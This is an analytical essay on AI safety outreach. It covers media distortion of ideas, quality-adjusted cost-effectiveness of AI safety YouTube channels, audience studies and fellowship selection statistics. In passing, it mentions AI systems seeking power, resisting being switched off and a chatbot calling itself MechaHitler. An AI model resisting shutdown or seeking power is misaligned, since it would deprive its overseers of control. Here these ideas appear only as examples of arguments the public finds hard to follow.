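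A bad article may also put off mainly people who were unlikely to join. In the discussion under *Revisiting EA's media policy*, a member from Seattle recalled being interviewed for an article about young philanthropists. The article turned out to be a complaint that they cared about poverty abroad instead of the opera, and she thought it made her sound stupid. Another member thought the article would have left likely recruits neutral or favourable, because anyone who objects to comparing causes at all was never going to join.

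The post's author went further and argued that distorted ideas can do good. The animal rights movement grew out of a changed version of the philosopher Peter Singer's argument for animal welfare, and eating less meat is a weaker version of the veganism he advocated. The author thinks both have helped animals a great deal. This is a fair challenge to Vaughan, who gave no data on how much harm distortion does. The argument applies better to public support than to research. Someone who has never heard of Singer can still do some good by eating less meat, but someone who half understands why an AI might resist being switched off is probably not ready to research it.

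### Some mistakes matter more than others

Vaughan later accepted that the harm depends on which idea is being spread. The founder of a new organisation for effective giving (donating to the charities that do the most good per pound) argued that some inaccurate coverage was better than none. Vaughan agreed that effective giving was fairly safe to spread, because it resembles what people already believe about charity and earlier publicity for it had done no obvious damage.

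By those tests, some AI safety ideas are much more likely than others to stay accurate when they reach a mass audience. "Companies should test their models before releasing them" resembles the rules for medicines and loses little accuracy in a headline. People are likely to misunderstand "An AI could seek power without anyone having built it to want power" because its only familiar counterpart is the robots in films, which suggest malice.

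AI safety's record with publicity is also less reassuring than that of effective giving, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reportedly helped prompt the founding of OpenAI. Conveying a message accurately doesn't prevent that kind of harm. *Superintelligence* is a long, careful book, and people can start an AI company because they understood its argument about how powerful the technology might be.

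### Who describes the field if it keeps quiet?

An organisation that tells its supporters to avoid journalists will get more of its coverage from people it can't influence. *Revisiting EA's media policy* gives an example from a hotel its author helped with in Blackpool, which housed effective altruists while they worked or studied. The organisers agreed to a visit from an enthusiastic journalist at *The Economist*, then withdrew the invitation on a friend's advice and turned him away at the door when he came anyway. His article reported that no resident was keen to talk, and ended with a neighbouring hotelier complaining about the noise.

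Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, replied that avoiding journalists is a healthy norm, like not smoking. Almost everyone he knew who had given such an interview in the previous ten years had regretted it, he wrote, because the journalist twisted their words. Others had given interviews and been content with them. One commenter remembered a survey of ordinary people who had been in the news, but couldn't find it. As they recalled, roughly 20% found the story accurate, 60% found minor errors and 20% found it badly wrong. Another suggested, half joking, that the movement should decide each interview request by coin toss and compare the resulting articles, which would test the effect of giving interviews.

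One campaigner accepted Vaughan's model but rejected the conclusion that effective altruists should stay off social media. The campaigner had spent more than six years using social media for political causes and had trained over 500 activists. They wrote that long conversations, books and podcasts should remain the main channels, but that people will discuss a movement on Twitter whether or not it has an account there, and newcomers will see a version of it that is slightly or badly wrong. An official account, they argued, can at least offer a more accurate version. They based this argument on experience and gave no measurements.

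AI safety researchers already speak publicly, and other people still describe their field in ways they dislike. In the *Fortune* article *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) wrote that extinction warnings also advertise the technology's power. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that they draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Lennard is criticising the heads of technology companies, who will go on talking about extinction whatever safety researchers do. If the researchers kept quiet, the public would hear the argument mainly from people with something to sell. That is a good reason for researchers to speak, but it doesn't show that speaking makes the coverage more accurate.

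### Long emails and short videos

In 2026 several people complained that the AI safety field communicates badly because it is too careful. One counted nine AI safety emails in a week, averaging 2,699 words, one of which recommended a six-hour podcast. This person thought *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had the public's attention until the field added too many qualifications. The proposed remedy is to frighten people first, with one line and no caveats, and explain later. In the experiment on nuclear energy, the later explanation corrected the facts but did not change the tone, which is a reason to be cautious about this plan.

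Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, makes a similar complaint and supports it with some results. Colleagues had warned the campaign group ControlAI that talking bluntly about extinction could backfire. It went ahead and briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year, 112 of whom backed its campaign. Alfour concludes that the colleagues were wrong. But ControlAI contacted those lawmakers by cold email and then spoke to them in briefings, which leave time for questions. Briefings score well on Vaughan's features, so the results are evidence that a blunt message can work in a good channel, but they provide little evidence about its effect in a bad one.

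Someone who used to work on growth at technology companies made the opposite complaint. The rule there was to remove mental effort, so that users feel something at once and can share it easily. Effective altruism's ideas, including its arguments about when advanced AI will arrive, require people to slow down and think. The writer argued that when one of these ideas goes viral, it's because someone has reduced it to a provocative soundbite, which researchers then spend hours correcting in threads.

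Even if everyone repeats a message word for word, the crude version can reach far more people than the careful one if people pass it on more often. This is a stronger argument than the game of telephone, which depends on people making mistakes. Suppose 1,000 people hear a careful version of an argument and another 1,000 hear a crude one. On average, each person who hears the careful version passes it to 0.9 others, and each person who hears the crude version passes it to 1.5. In the tenth round, the careful version reaches about 350 new people and the crude one about 58,000. The Santa Fe Institute (2025) has described a mathematical model in which the idea itself also changes as it spreads and can gain strength.

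A bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026 was close to an experiment on this question. Nearly 60 content creators lived there rent-free for a month on condition that they posted a short video every day. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, the organisers worked hard to persuade them that they didn't have to post about AI, and said they would welcome videos arguing against extinction risk. The reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that argued against it. The creators repeated the message that AI will kill us with almost nobody controlling what they said, but they had volunteered to live with AI safety people, including visiting experts, so they were not a neutral audience.

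The same bootcamp also produced the best counterexample. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, made a TikTok correcting false claims about how much water data centres use. It got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, while a long and influential article debunking the same claims got 452 likes. So a factual correction can go viral as a short video, at least when it is surprising. NessAiver then posted another video to add nuance, but it is unknown how many viewers of the first video saw it.

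To reach a large audience, an organisation usually has to let someone else present its message. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that ControlAI's own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views across 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator had 1.6 million.

### What do audiences understand afterwards?

No published study seems to have tested whether people who watch or read something about AI risk can explain its argument correctly afterwards. The available studies measure worry, belief and confidence.

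Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes a study in which 500 Americans and Dutch people each saw one of ten news articles or videos, including a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study counted any increase as greater awareness, even if the viewer had misunderstood the video and panicked.

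In a pilot by Noah Wilson, 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, spent about three minutes on one of four short texts, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. A story about gradually losing control to AI raised concern the most. A text on instrumental convergence, which explained why an AI with almost any goal might seek resources and try to avoid being switched off, raised it the least, about a third less than the story. The difference could be due to chance, but a communicator who picked the most persuasive text would have dropped the one that explained the mechanism. Only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) had heard of instrumental convergence.

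In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event was a good channel by Vaughan's standards. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put counterarguments to him for 35, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came and 89 answered both surveys. The 15 who had known only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk by 12 percentage points on average, and their confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Familiarity with the subject had no significant relation to people's estimates before the event, but afterwards people who knew less gave higher estimates.

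Kestin and Soares read the rise in confidence as a sign of greater clarity. It could equally be a sign that the speaker was persuasive, and the survey had no question that would distinguish the two explanations. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study.

Other projects come closer to measuring understanding. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) tested an interactive guide to facial recognition's uses with 140 people. Of those who used it, 53% thought it covered risks, benefits and safeguards comprehensively, compared with 32% for a simpler version, but this measures their opinion of the guide rather than their understanding. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants wrote about AI in their own words before and after reading, so that researchers could see whether they had started to describe it in more human-like terms. The same method would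 work for checking whether readers can restate an argument. An undergraduate at Berkeley asked for $14,800 on the funding site Manifund to run eight watch parties of ten people each and measure what the viewers understood, with four experts checking the marking scheme.

*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports that the average viewer watched 29% of the *AI 2027* video and 35% of the next one. A large part of the audience would have missed a qualification in the second half of either video.

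Vaughan's model therefore rests on an analogy, some bad headlines about earning to give, and laboratory evidence about other subjects. The laboratory evidence supports the claim that retelling removes detail. No comparable evidence supports the ranking of channels, and one result from medical training counts against it. The maker of an interactive video course in resuscitation reports that people who took it did 29% better on a test six months later than people taught face to face. This result may not carry over to AI risk, because resuscitation is a procedure rather than an argument, and an interactive course gives feedback that a YouTube video doesn't. Researchers could run a delayed test for AI risk too, by randomly assigning people to a video, an article or a conversation, asking them a month later to explain the argument to a friend, and then questioning the friend.

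## What does money spent on mass media buy?

An accurate message can still be poor value if hardly anyone acts on it. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, published by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen in September 2025, estimates how much attention the main AI safety YouTube channels got for their money. They modeled their approach on that of GiveWell, which estimates how much good global health charities do per dollar and publishes its spreadsheets so that readers can change the assumptions. Abramovitch and Chen disclosed that they had a stake in the answer, since both worked with Manifund, which had funded AI safety videos and was considering a fellowship for people who make them.

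### The formula

Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Dividing by the cost of the videos gives adjusted minutes per dollar. The first three factors multiply to the total time people spent watching. The evaluator chooses the other three:

- Qa is the quality of the audience. A person picked at random from the whole world scores 1, and someone with more influence or money, or at a turning point in their career, scores more. Most audiences should score between 1 and 10, but an audience consisting only of the US president might score a billion.
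- Qf is fidelity, which here covers both how important the message is and how well the video conveys it. The yardstick is an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If you would swap two minutes of some other video for one minute of Miles, that video scores 0.5.
- Qm is alignment of message, from −1 to 1. A video that conveys exactly what the evaluator wants scores 1, and one that conveys the opposite scores −1.

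In theory, Qa could also be negative for viewers it would be better not to reach, but Abramovitch suggested ignoring this. The formula therefore subtracts nothing if, for example, a video inspires someone to found an AI company.

Costs include the creators' time, even if nobody paid them for it, and the authors subtracted any income from advertising and sponsorship.

| Channel | Cost | How the authors arrived at it |
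|---|---|---|
| AI in Context (first long video) | $126,000 | $50,750 of direct costs and about $75,200 of staff time |
| AI Species | $200,000 | $100,000 of spending and a year of the creator's time |
| Cognitive Revolution | $250,000 | $750,000 over two years, less $500,000 of revenue |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | An assumed $100,000 a year for ten years |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | The channel's own total |

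Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce about 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, had the most views but ranked eighth. Abramovitch attributed this to the channel's costs, which he said were higher than everyone else's combined.

Subtracting revenue from costs means a show can score higher without being watched more. If the Cognitive Revolution podcast had earned another $200,000, its net cost would have fallen to $50,000 and its score would have risen fivefold, even with the same viewing time. Abramovitch admitted that revenue "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

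### One channel, two audience scores

For Miles, Abramovitch multiplied each video's views by its length and assumed that people watched a third of it, which gave 31.6 million minutes. At a cost of $1 million, that is 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's fidelity is 1 by definition and his message also scored 1, so only the audience score changes the result. His audience received a score of 12, which makes 379 adjusted minutes per dollar. With the score of 4 given to Rational Animations' audience, he would get 126.

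The first result is above the range for good channels and the second is below it, although the videos, viewers and costs are the same. The score of 12 came mainly from an informal poll. Over three days Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked, and nearly everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch messaged four of the 50, who were acquaintances in the field, and met the rest at a social evening and at Mox, a San Francisco venue that hosts AI safety events. He acknowledged that this biased the sample towards the field.

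The poll shows that Miles is well known among people close to AI safety, but not what his typical viewer is like. Even if almost everyone in the field has seen his videos, most of his viewers may never join it. Miles also started early, and for most of the past decade he was almost the only person making such videos.

Abramovitch's better argument for the high score was that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile, a computer science channel whose audience is young and technical. Trading firms pay heavily to advertise on mathematics channels with modest audiences because a few of the viewers could become traders. But this is the argument for targeted recruitment, which holds that a few well-chosen people are worth far more than a crowd. Anyone who accepts it will give technical viewers a high score, and channels that reach them will then rate higher under the formula.

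The same scores can compare a video with Arkose's calls to researchers. Viewers had watched the AI in Context video about *AI 2027* for 84 million minutes by December 2025. That is 168 million adjusted minutes, given an audience score of 4, a fidelity score of 0.5 (half of Miles's) and a message score of 1. Arkose's 311 calls lasted about 11,500 minutes. With conversations scored 1 for both fidelity and message, the calls would match the video's adjusted minutes if the average researcher's audience score were about 15,000. The authors expected normal scores to lie between 0.1 and 100 but allowed a billion for the president, and their method doesn't specify how to score a professor of machine learning.

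### Is that cheap?

The authors compared their results with three other ways to buy attention:

- Advertising a video on YouTube costs about 3 cents for 15 seconds, or roughly 8 minutes per dollar.
- A 30-second advertisement at the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also comes to about 8 minutes per dollar, or 24 if an American audience scores 3.
- Paying people the average world wage of $6 an hour to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar.

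The first and third figures have no quality adjustment, so comparing them with 150 to 300 adjusted minutes is misleading. A fairer comparison uses Mox's estimate that AI safety videos get about 120 unadjusted minutes per dollar, which appeared in its advertisement for a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators. That is still 15 times as much as YouTube advertising gets.

But an advertiser can buy another million minutes at about the same price, whereas nobody can guarantee another hit. The 120-minute figure is an average over channels already known well enough to make the list, so it is a poor forecast for 20 new channels. Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured averages and that a funder should care about what the next dollar buys.

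By 80,000 Hours' own accounting, AI in Context's first video cost $160,000 and got more than 500 minutes per dollar. The second, about an incident in which the chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, cost $174,000 and got about 150. Messinger had predicted such a drop before the second video came out. That video was still a success, but a funder who expected it to match the first would have overestimated its minutes per dollar by a factor of more than three.

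The $160,000 also does not include what 80,000 Hours spent building the newsletter in which it promoted the first video. The newsletter went to about 500,000 people, and 80,000 Hours had gathered those subscribers over years, with a good deal of advertising money. A new channel with the same budget would not have that audience.

### Errors in the data

Michaël Trazzi, who hosts a podcast called The Inside View and posts interview clips on TikTok, objected that his score of 18 minutes per dollar was based on about a tenth of his clips' real viewing time and on costs of $24,000 instead of $8,000. He wrote that his corrections raised the score to 389.

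Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewing time but received view counts, which he had to convert. He stood by his treatment of costs and raised the figure to $26,000, because Trazzi had posted for 13 weeks and had asked for $2,000 a week. He argued that if unpaid work counted as free, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves for a while. Trazzi accepted the $26,000 for the sake of argument, which puts his 4.15 million minutes at 160 per dollar.

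Trazzi described the 18 and the 389 as quality-adjusted, but from the arithmetic both appear to be raw minutes. Abramovitch had given the TikTok account a combined quality score of 0.1, which turns 160 raw minutes into 16 adjusted ones. Trazzi first gave himself a score of 2, then halved it after another commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much of what they see. A score of 1 leaves the 160 minutes unchanged, so the two men's estimates differ by a factor of ten even though they agree on the cost and the viewing time.

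Trazzi also found that the authors had credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with 17 million views, which was the total for the institute's whole channel, including three popular films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. He counted about 1 million for the podcast. He thought that assuming people watch a third of each video was too generous for podcasts, since viewers of his own most popular ones watched 12% on average. Abramovitch agreed that the institute's figure was very uncertain. He had used real viewing data where creators had sent it to him.

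Some podcasts also pay to promote their episodes. Abramovitch saw nothing wrong with this, because the costs include that money. Trazzi answered that if most of a video's views come from advertisements, and the evaluator assumes those viewers watched a third of it, the result just measures the price of YouTube advertising.

The largest correction came from Miles. He wrote that his own channel had 46 million minutes of viewing, not 31.6 million, and that his Computerphile videos added an estimated 97 million. An AI search tool had put his total funding at about $300,000, less than he remembered. From these figures, he calculated that the authors had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. That factor is too high, because someone else paid to produce the Computerphile videos and, as Chen explained, the authors' $1 million cost estimate was meant to include income Miles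 had given up. With that cost estimate and Miles's viewing figure for his own channel alone, the adjusted minutes per dollar rise from 379 to 557.

Trazzi had offered to help with the data and suggested delaying publication. Chen said that he and Abramovitch had about a quarter of one person's working time for the project and preferred to publish early and take corrections in public. Chen was more confident in the ranking of the channels than in the value of an adjusted minute.

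### Minutes or actions?

Several readers objected to counting minutes at all. A viewer's first minute on the subject probably matters more than their hundredth, so counting minutes favours long videos. One reader ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by AI in Context with 36, Miles with 7 and Rational Animations with 5. Abramovitch replied by asking when anyone had last done something because of a one-minute video. The creator of AI Species agreed with him. In his experience, advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times as much for a view of a long video as for a view of a short one, because short clips rarely persuade anyone to buy or join anything. Advertisers are looking for customers, though, so their prices are weak evidence about who becomes a researcher.

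Trazzi thought the authors should count what viewers do. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video solely to get people to email their political representatives about AI. It got about 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations' video with ControlAI got 1.4 million views and, as far as Trazzi could learn, led to far fewer emails. If the aim was emails, ranking the two videos by minutes watched would put them in the wrong order.

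Career changes are much harder to count, because people may watch a video years before they change jobs. Trazzi warned that judging videos by immediate actions could therefore be short-sighted. Abramovitch agreed that he ultimately wanted to buy actions such as career changes, but defended minutes watched as a rough measure of engagement.

### What followed the big videos, books and films?

80,000 Hours is the best place to look for a link between reaching a wide audience and recruiting researchers, because it makes the videos and helps people find jobs. Its *Half-year update* (2026) reports about 181 new placements from the job board, based on a survey of 91 employers. De Santis reported in *80 000 hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the headhunting service had helped place more than 40 people since 2025. Not all of these jobs are in AI safety. For its videos, 80,000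 Hours reported views and staff numbers.

80,000 Hours' first video cost 11 cents per hour watched and its second cost 39 cents. The organisation guessed that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website, because viewers are less likely to be the people it wants and are probably paying less attention. On that estimate, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. The organisation thought that even the worst case compared well with some of its other programmes. For comparison, a reader of 80,000 Hours' review divided the organisation's whole 2024 budget by the hours people spent on its content and got $18 per hour, though that budget also pays for career advice and the job board.

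Between 2023 and mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The results mostly met or beat its expectations, and its newsletter grew from 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. Then an internal analysis found that the advertisements cost too much for each especially promising user they attracted. 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and moved towards content that people find for themselves, starting with video. This is the strongest evidence available that outreach can win attention cheaply without being a cheap way to find good recruits. The finding may not apply to documentaries, because people who choose to watch for ten minutes differ from people who click on an advertisement. 80,000 Hours has not published the same analysis for its videos.

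Applications for its one-to-one career advice rose from 5,663 in 2022 to 9,444 in 2024, while the number of calls fell slightly, from 1,423 to 1,317. Greater reach probably produced some of the extra applications. The organisation was short of advisers and had raised its standard for accepting people, so the fall in calls doesn't show that the new applicants were worse.

80,000 Hours decided that its earlier videos could have made the next steps clearer, so for its third long video, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it built a web page that directs viewers to further reading, training or jobs. If it records how many viewers go from that page to a course or a fellowship application, it will have a figure that no one in this debate has yet.

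Yudkowsky and Soares's book seems to have influenced politicians more than it has helped recruitment, judging by what MIRI, the research institute where they work, has reported. MIRI wrote that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but that it remained to be seen whether they would act. When 80,000 Hours released a new edition of its career guide in 2023, newsletter sign-ups were 212% higher in the first month than in the month before. Subscribing to a newsletter is far from taking a job, and the guide was written for people choosing a career, so it should do better at recruitment than a book written to alarm the public.

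There is even less evidence about films. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama by Suzy Shepherd about superintelligent AI, had about 507,000 views by September 2025. A reader of the YouTube estimate assumed that viewers watched a third of the film and used its $20,000 prize as a stand-in for its cost, which gives 228 minutes of viewing per dollar. The reader thought the film had helped make the subject respectable but didn't expect it to create any researchers.

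The evidence that videos produce researchers comes from people who credit videos with their own path into the field, chiefly those by Miles. Three people in a casual sample of 50 did so, which is a striking number, and somebody should put the same question to a proper sample of researchers. That survey would cost little and be more informative than a better count of minutes watched.

### Compared with a fellowship place

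Comparing mass media with training requires the full cost of a fellowship place, of which a MATS fellow's stipend of about $11,500 is only a part. If, purely for illustration, a place costs $50,000 in all and raises a fellow's chance of working in AI safety by 15 percentage points, each additional researcher would cost about $333,000. Videos costing $160,000 each would roughly match that if every two added one researcher.

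That is a very low bar for a video with 8.9 million views. If one viewer in a million entered the field because of it, the cost would be about $18,000 per person. This is why supporters of broad outreach don't worry much about poor conversion rates, and they have a point.

This calculation overstates the value of video because most of those nine people would still need training. If fellowships have room for them, the video and the fellowship both deserve some of the credit. If fellowships are full, the nine would mostly take places from other applicants, and the video would add to the field only to the extent that they became better researchers than the people they replaced.

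## When does a wider pool of applicants raise quality, and when does it lower it?

Whether newcomers to a full fellowship turn out better than the applicants they displace depends on how many people apply, how good they are, and how well the fellowship can tell them apart. Personnel psychologists have had a formula for this since the 1960s, which *Continuous and monetary utility*, a guide to software for valuing hiring methods, sets out:

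average quality of those admitted = selection accuracy × selection intensity

Quality means how well people later perform, in standard deviations above the average applicant. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above the average, and one in 44 is more than two above it. Selection intensity is how far the admitted applicants' scores lie above the average score, also in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the intensity depends only on p, the share of applicants admitted:

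intensity = φ(z) ÷ p

where z is the score that a share p of applicants exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point.

A fellowship with 50 places, 1,000 applicants and a selection accuracy of 0.5 admits 5%, so z is 1.645, φ(z) is 0.103 and the intensity is 2.06. The average fellow will be 0.5 × 2.06 = 1.03 standard deviations better than the average applicant. The fellows' scores were 2.06 standard deviations above average, so half of their apparent lead was luck. Choosing the highest scorers tends to favor people whose scores overstate their ability. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, relates this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

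If another 1,000 equally good people apply for the same 50 places, the selection intensity rises to 2.34 and the fellows' average to 1.17. Doubling the pool again, to 4,000, raises the average to 1.29. If the fellowship doubled its places each time the pool doubled, the average would stay at 1.03.

In the time it takes to read 2,000 applications once, the fellowship could have two people read each of the original 1,000. If the readers' errors are independent, averaging their scores raises the accuracy from 0.5 to 0.63 and the fellows' average to 1.30, which beats doubling the pool. But readers tend to make some of the same mistakes, because they see the same thin CV and may share tastes. Arbuzov gives a formula for how much this matters. If the two readers' errors correlate at 0.5, the fellows' average is only 1.14, slightly worse than doubling the pool. Twelve judges whose biases correlate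 at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges.

### Adding weaker applicants

Suppose instead that the second thousand are one standard deviation weaker on average, and that the fellowship scores everyone regardless of where they came from. At an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of one standard deviation in quality produces a gap of only half a standard deviation in scores. Newcomers take about 12 of the 50 places. They average 0.31 in quality, while the applicants they displace would have averaged 0.85. This dilution lowers the fellows' overall average from 1.03 to 0.90.

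The newcomers can be weaker than the original applicants without lowering the average quality of the people admitted. Those who get in replace the weakest people the fellowship would otherwise have admitted, so the average falls only if they are worse than the people they replace. In this example, the average would stay the same if the second thousand applicants were about a third of a standard deviation weaker than the first.

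The more accurate the selection, the less harm weak applicants do:

| Selection accuracy | 1,000 applicants | With 1,000 more, equally good | With 1,000 more, one standard deviation weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (places drawn by lot) | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 1.65 | 1.87 | 1.64 |

Dilution therefore occurs only when the newcomers are much weaker, selection is fairly inaccurate, and selectors ignore where applicants came from. An online forum or student group that takes everyone is close to the top row, where weaker newcomers have their full effect. A fellowship with a selection accuracy of 0.8 would barely be affected.

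If the 12 newcomers took extra places instead of other people's, the average would still fall, but the field would gain 12 people who are better than the average original applicant. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of mentors' time they would take. A fellowship with a fixed number of places fills them even in a bad year, while one with a fixed standard may leave places empty. Arbuzov simulated 100 candidates competing for ten places when the quality of the pool drifts without the selectors noticing. Taking the top ten achieved 96% of the quality that a perfect selector would have. Using a bar set in advance achieved between 64% and 85%, and most of the shortfall came from unfilled places. This favours fixing the number of places, unless a poor fellow is worse than an empty place.

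The table also assumes that accuracy stays the same as the pool grows. Accuracy could fall if reviewers have less time for each application, or if more applicants learn to game the tests. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that in the summer 2026 round, people who cheated on a test of research taste scored well on it, although mentors rarely ranked them. But a pool with many plainly unsuitable people is easier to sort.

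### Does wider publicity bring in weaker people?

*Evidence of differences in applicant pool quality* compares 391 applicant pools at firms competing for the same kinds of recruits and finds that quality, measured by university grades, differs substantially between pools. Boudreau and Rynes argued in *Role of Recruitment in Staffing Utility Analysis* (1985) that calculations of the value of selecting among applicants should include the effects of recruitment. Neither work is about AI safety.

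There is little evidence on this question for AI safety. MATS advertised its summer 2023 programme on Twitter and through Robert Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected the average applicant to be somewhat weaker as a result, but *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* reports no massive influx from those sources while applications were still open. MATS has since had much larger pools, and *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 878 completed applications for cohort 7 and 2,210 for cohort 10, the summer 2026 round. Its text describes a shift towards applicants with fewer qualifications and a growing share whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 38% to 35%. The share with doctorates fell from 28% in cohort 9 to 8% in cohort 10, but the categories for cohort 10 add up to only 75%, so missing answers may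 explain the drop.

A falling acceptance rate does not guarantee better fellows. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* explains that MATS accepted 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. With a selection accuracy of 0.5, a fall from 33% in summer 2022 to 7% would make fellows about 0.4 standard deviations better if applicants were as good as before, but no better if the average applicant had become 0.4 standard deviations weaker.

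Mentors' ratings don't show which of these happened. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 out of ten for cohorts 6 to 9, with no clear trend. The formula wouldn't predict a clear trend over those cohorts. Completed applications rose by two-thirds between cohorts 7 and 8, but the number of fellows also rose, enough to keep the expected gain below a tenth of a rating point. Mentors may also have come to expect more of fellows.

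No programme has published data on applicant quality by recruitment channel. This is the most useful data a fellowship could add to the debate, because broad outreach could raise or lower the quality of its intake depending on how good the applicants from each channel are.

### Taking the source into account

A fellowship that knows the second thousand are weaker can allow for it. Its best estimate of an applicant's quality is

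expected quality = average quality of the source + accuracy × score

where the score is in standard deviations above the average for that source. In the example, the last original applicant to get a place has an expected quality of 0.82. A newcomer starts from −1 and would have to score 3.64 standard deviations above other newcomers to match that. Only about one in 7,500 does, so the fellowship would admit a newcomer once every seven or eight rounds. The fellows' average stays at 1.03, and the fellowship has lost only the time it spent reading.

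The rule also introduces prestige bias, because it judges people partly by the group they come from. It demands a far better application from anyone whose group has a poor reputation, whether the group is a YouTube audience or a little-known university. If the reputation is wrong and the newcomers are as good as everyone else, the fellowship gets an average of 1.03 instead of 1.17. That loss of 0.14 is close to the 0.13 lost by ignoring a real difference, so in this example a selector who isn't sure whether a source is weaker risks about as much by applying the rule as by not applying it.

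Ignoring an applicant's source is an easier mistake to discover than wrongly marking newcomers down. A fellowship that ignores the source will admit some newcomers and can see how they do. One that wrongly marks them down admits almost none, so it gets no evidence that it was wrong. Such a fellowship could reserve a few places for promising people from unfamiliar sources and compare their later work with that of other fellows near the cutoff. Under the standard test Arbuzov describes, if people who just got in from one group outperform those from another, the cutoff was probably too high for the first group. Comparing everyone admitted from each group can mislead, and so can comparing people at the cutoff if the groups differ in average quality.

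Where applicants come from already counts in selection, partly through their referees. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows in cohort 9 with a reference from an AI safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the rest. But once reviewers' scores were taken into account, the reference didn't improve the prediction at all. A mentor who sees a good review score and then gives extra credit for the reference may be counting the same evidence twice.

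Unfamiliar applicants can also be harder to judge without being any worse. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) models two groups of equal quality, one of which gets noisier scores. When a selector takes fewer than half of all applicants by score alone, too many come from the noisier group, because lucky errors put more of its members at the top. Accepting the same share of each group then raises the average quality of those selected.

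For instance, a fellowship might judge 1,000 insiders with an accuracy of 0.6 and 1,000 outsiders with an accuracy of 0.4. If it takes the 50 highest raw scores, about 45 will belong to outsiders, and the fellows' average quality will be 0.94. Taking 25 from each group raises the average to 1.17. A selector who knew both accuracies and used them perfectly would admit only about five outsiders and get 1.25. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) explains that when evidence about individuals is noisier, a well-informed selector gives more weight to what is typical of their group, which makes the group's members look more alike. So even an unprejudiced selector can end up taking very few outsiders, because it is hard to tell which of them are outstanding. A better test for outsiders would help both them and the fellowship.

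### If a few people do most of the good

Many people in AI safety think that a few researchers produce most of the value, so researchers' value may follow a heavy-tailed distribution rather than a bell curve. Published output does look heavy-tailed. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of scientists with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², so about 60% have only one. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 12 of the 26 fellows whose last cohort was 5.0 had no publication on record, although the group averaged about 42 citations. But papers and citations are crude measures of value, and they also reflect luck, funding and the choice of supervisor, so they don't show that talent at entry is equally uneven.

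A heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few people produce much of the value, doesn't by itself reverse the results above. Suppose a person's value is e^(1.5q), where q is their quality in standard deviations. The top tenth of applicants then produce 59% of the value, and the top hundredth produce 20%. The 50 fellows chosen from the original thousand are worth, on average, 3.7 times as much as the average applicant. Adding 1,000 equally good applicants raises this figure to 4.5. Adding 1,000 weaker ones, and selecting fellows without considering which group they came from, lowers it to 3.4.

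Supporters of broad outreach conclude that the field should consider as many people as it can. The original thousand applicants include ten in the top 1%, and a fellowship with an accuracy of 0.5 admits only three or four of them. If a second thousand of the same quality applied, there would be twenty such applicants, and the fellowship, still with 50 places, would admit about five of them.

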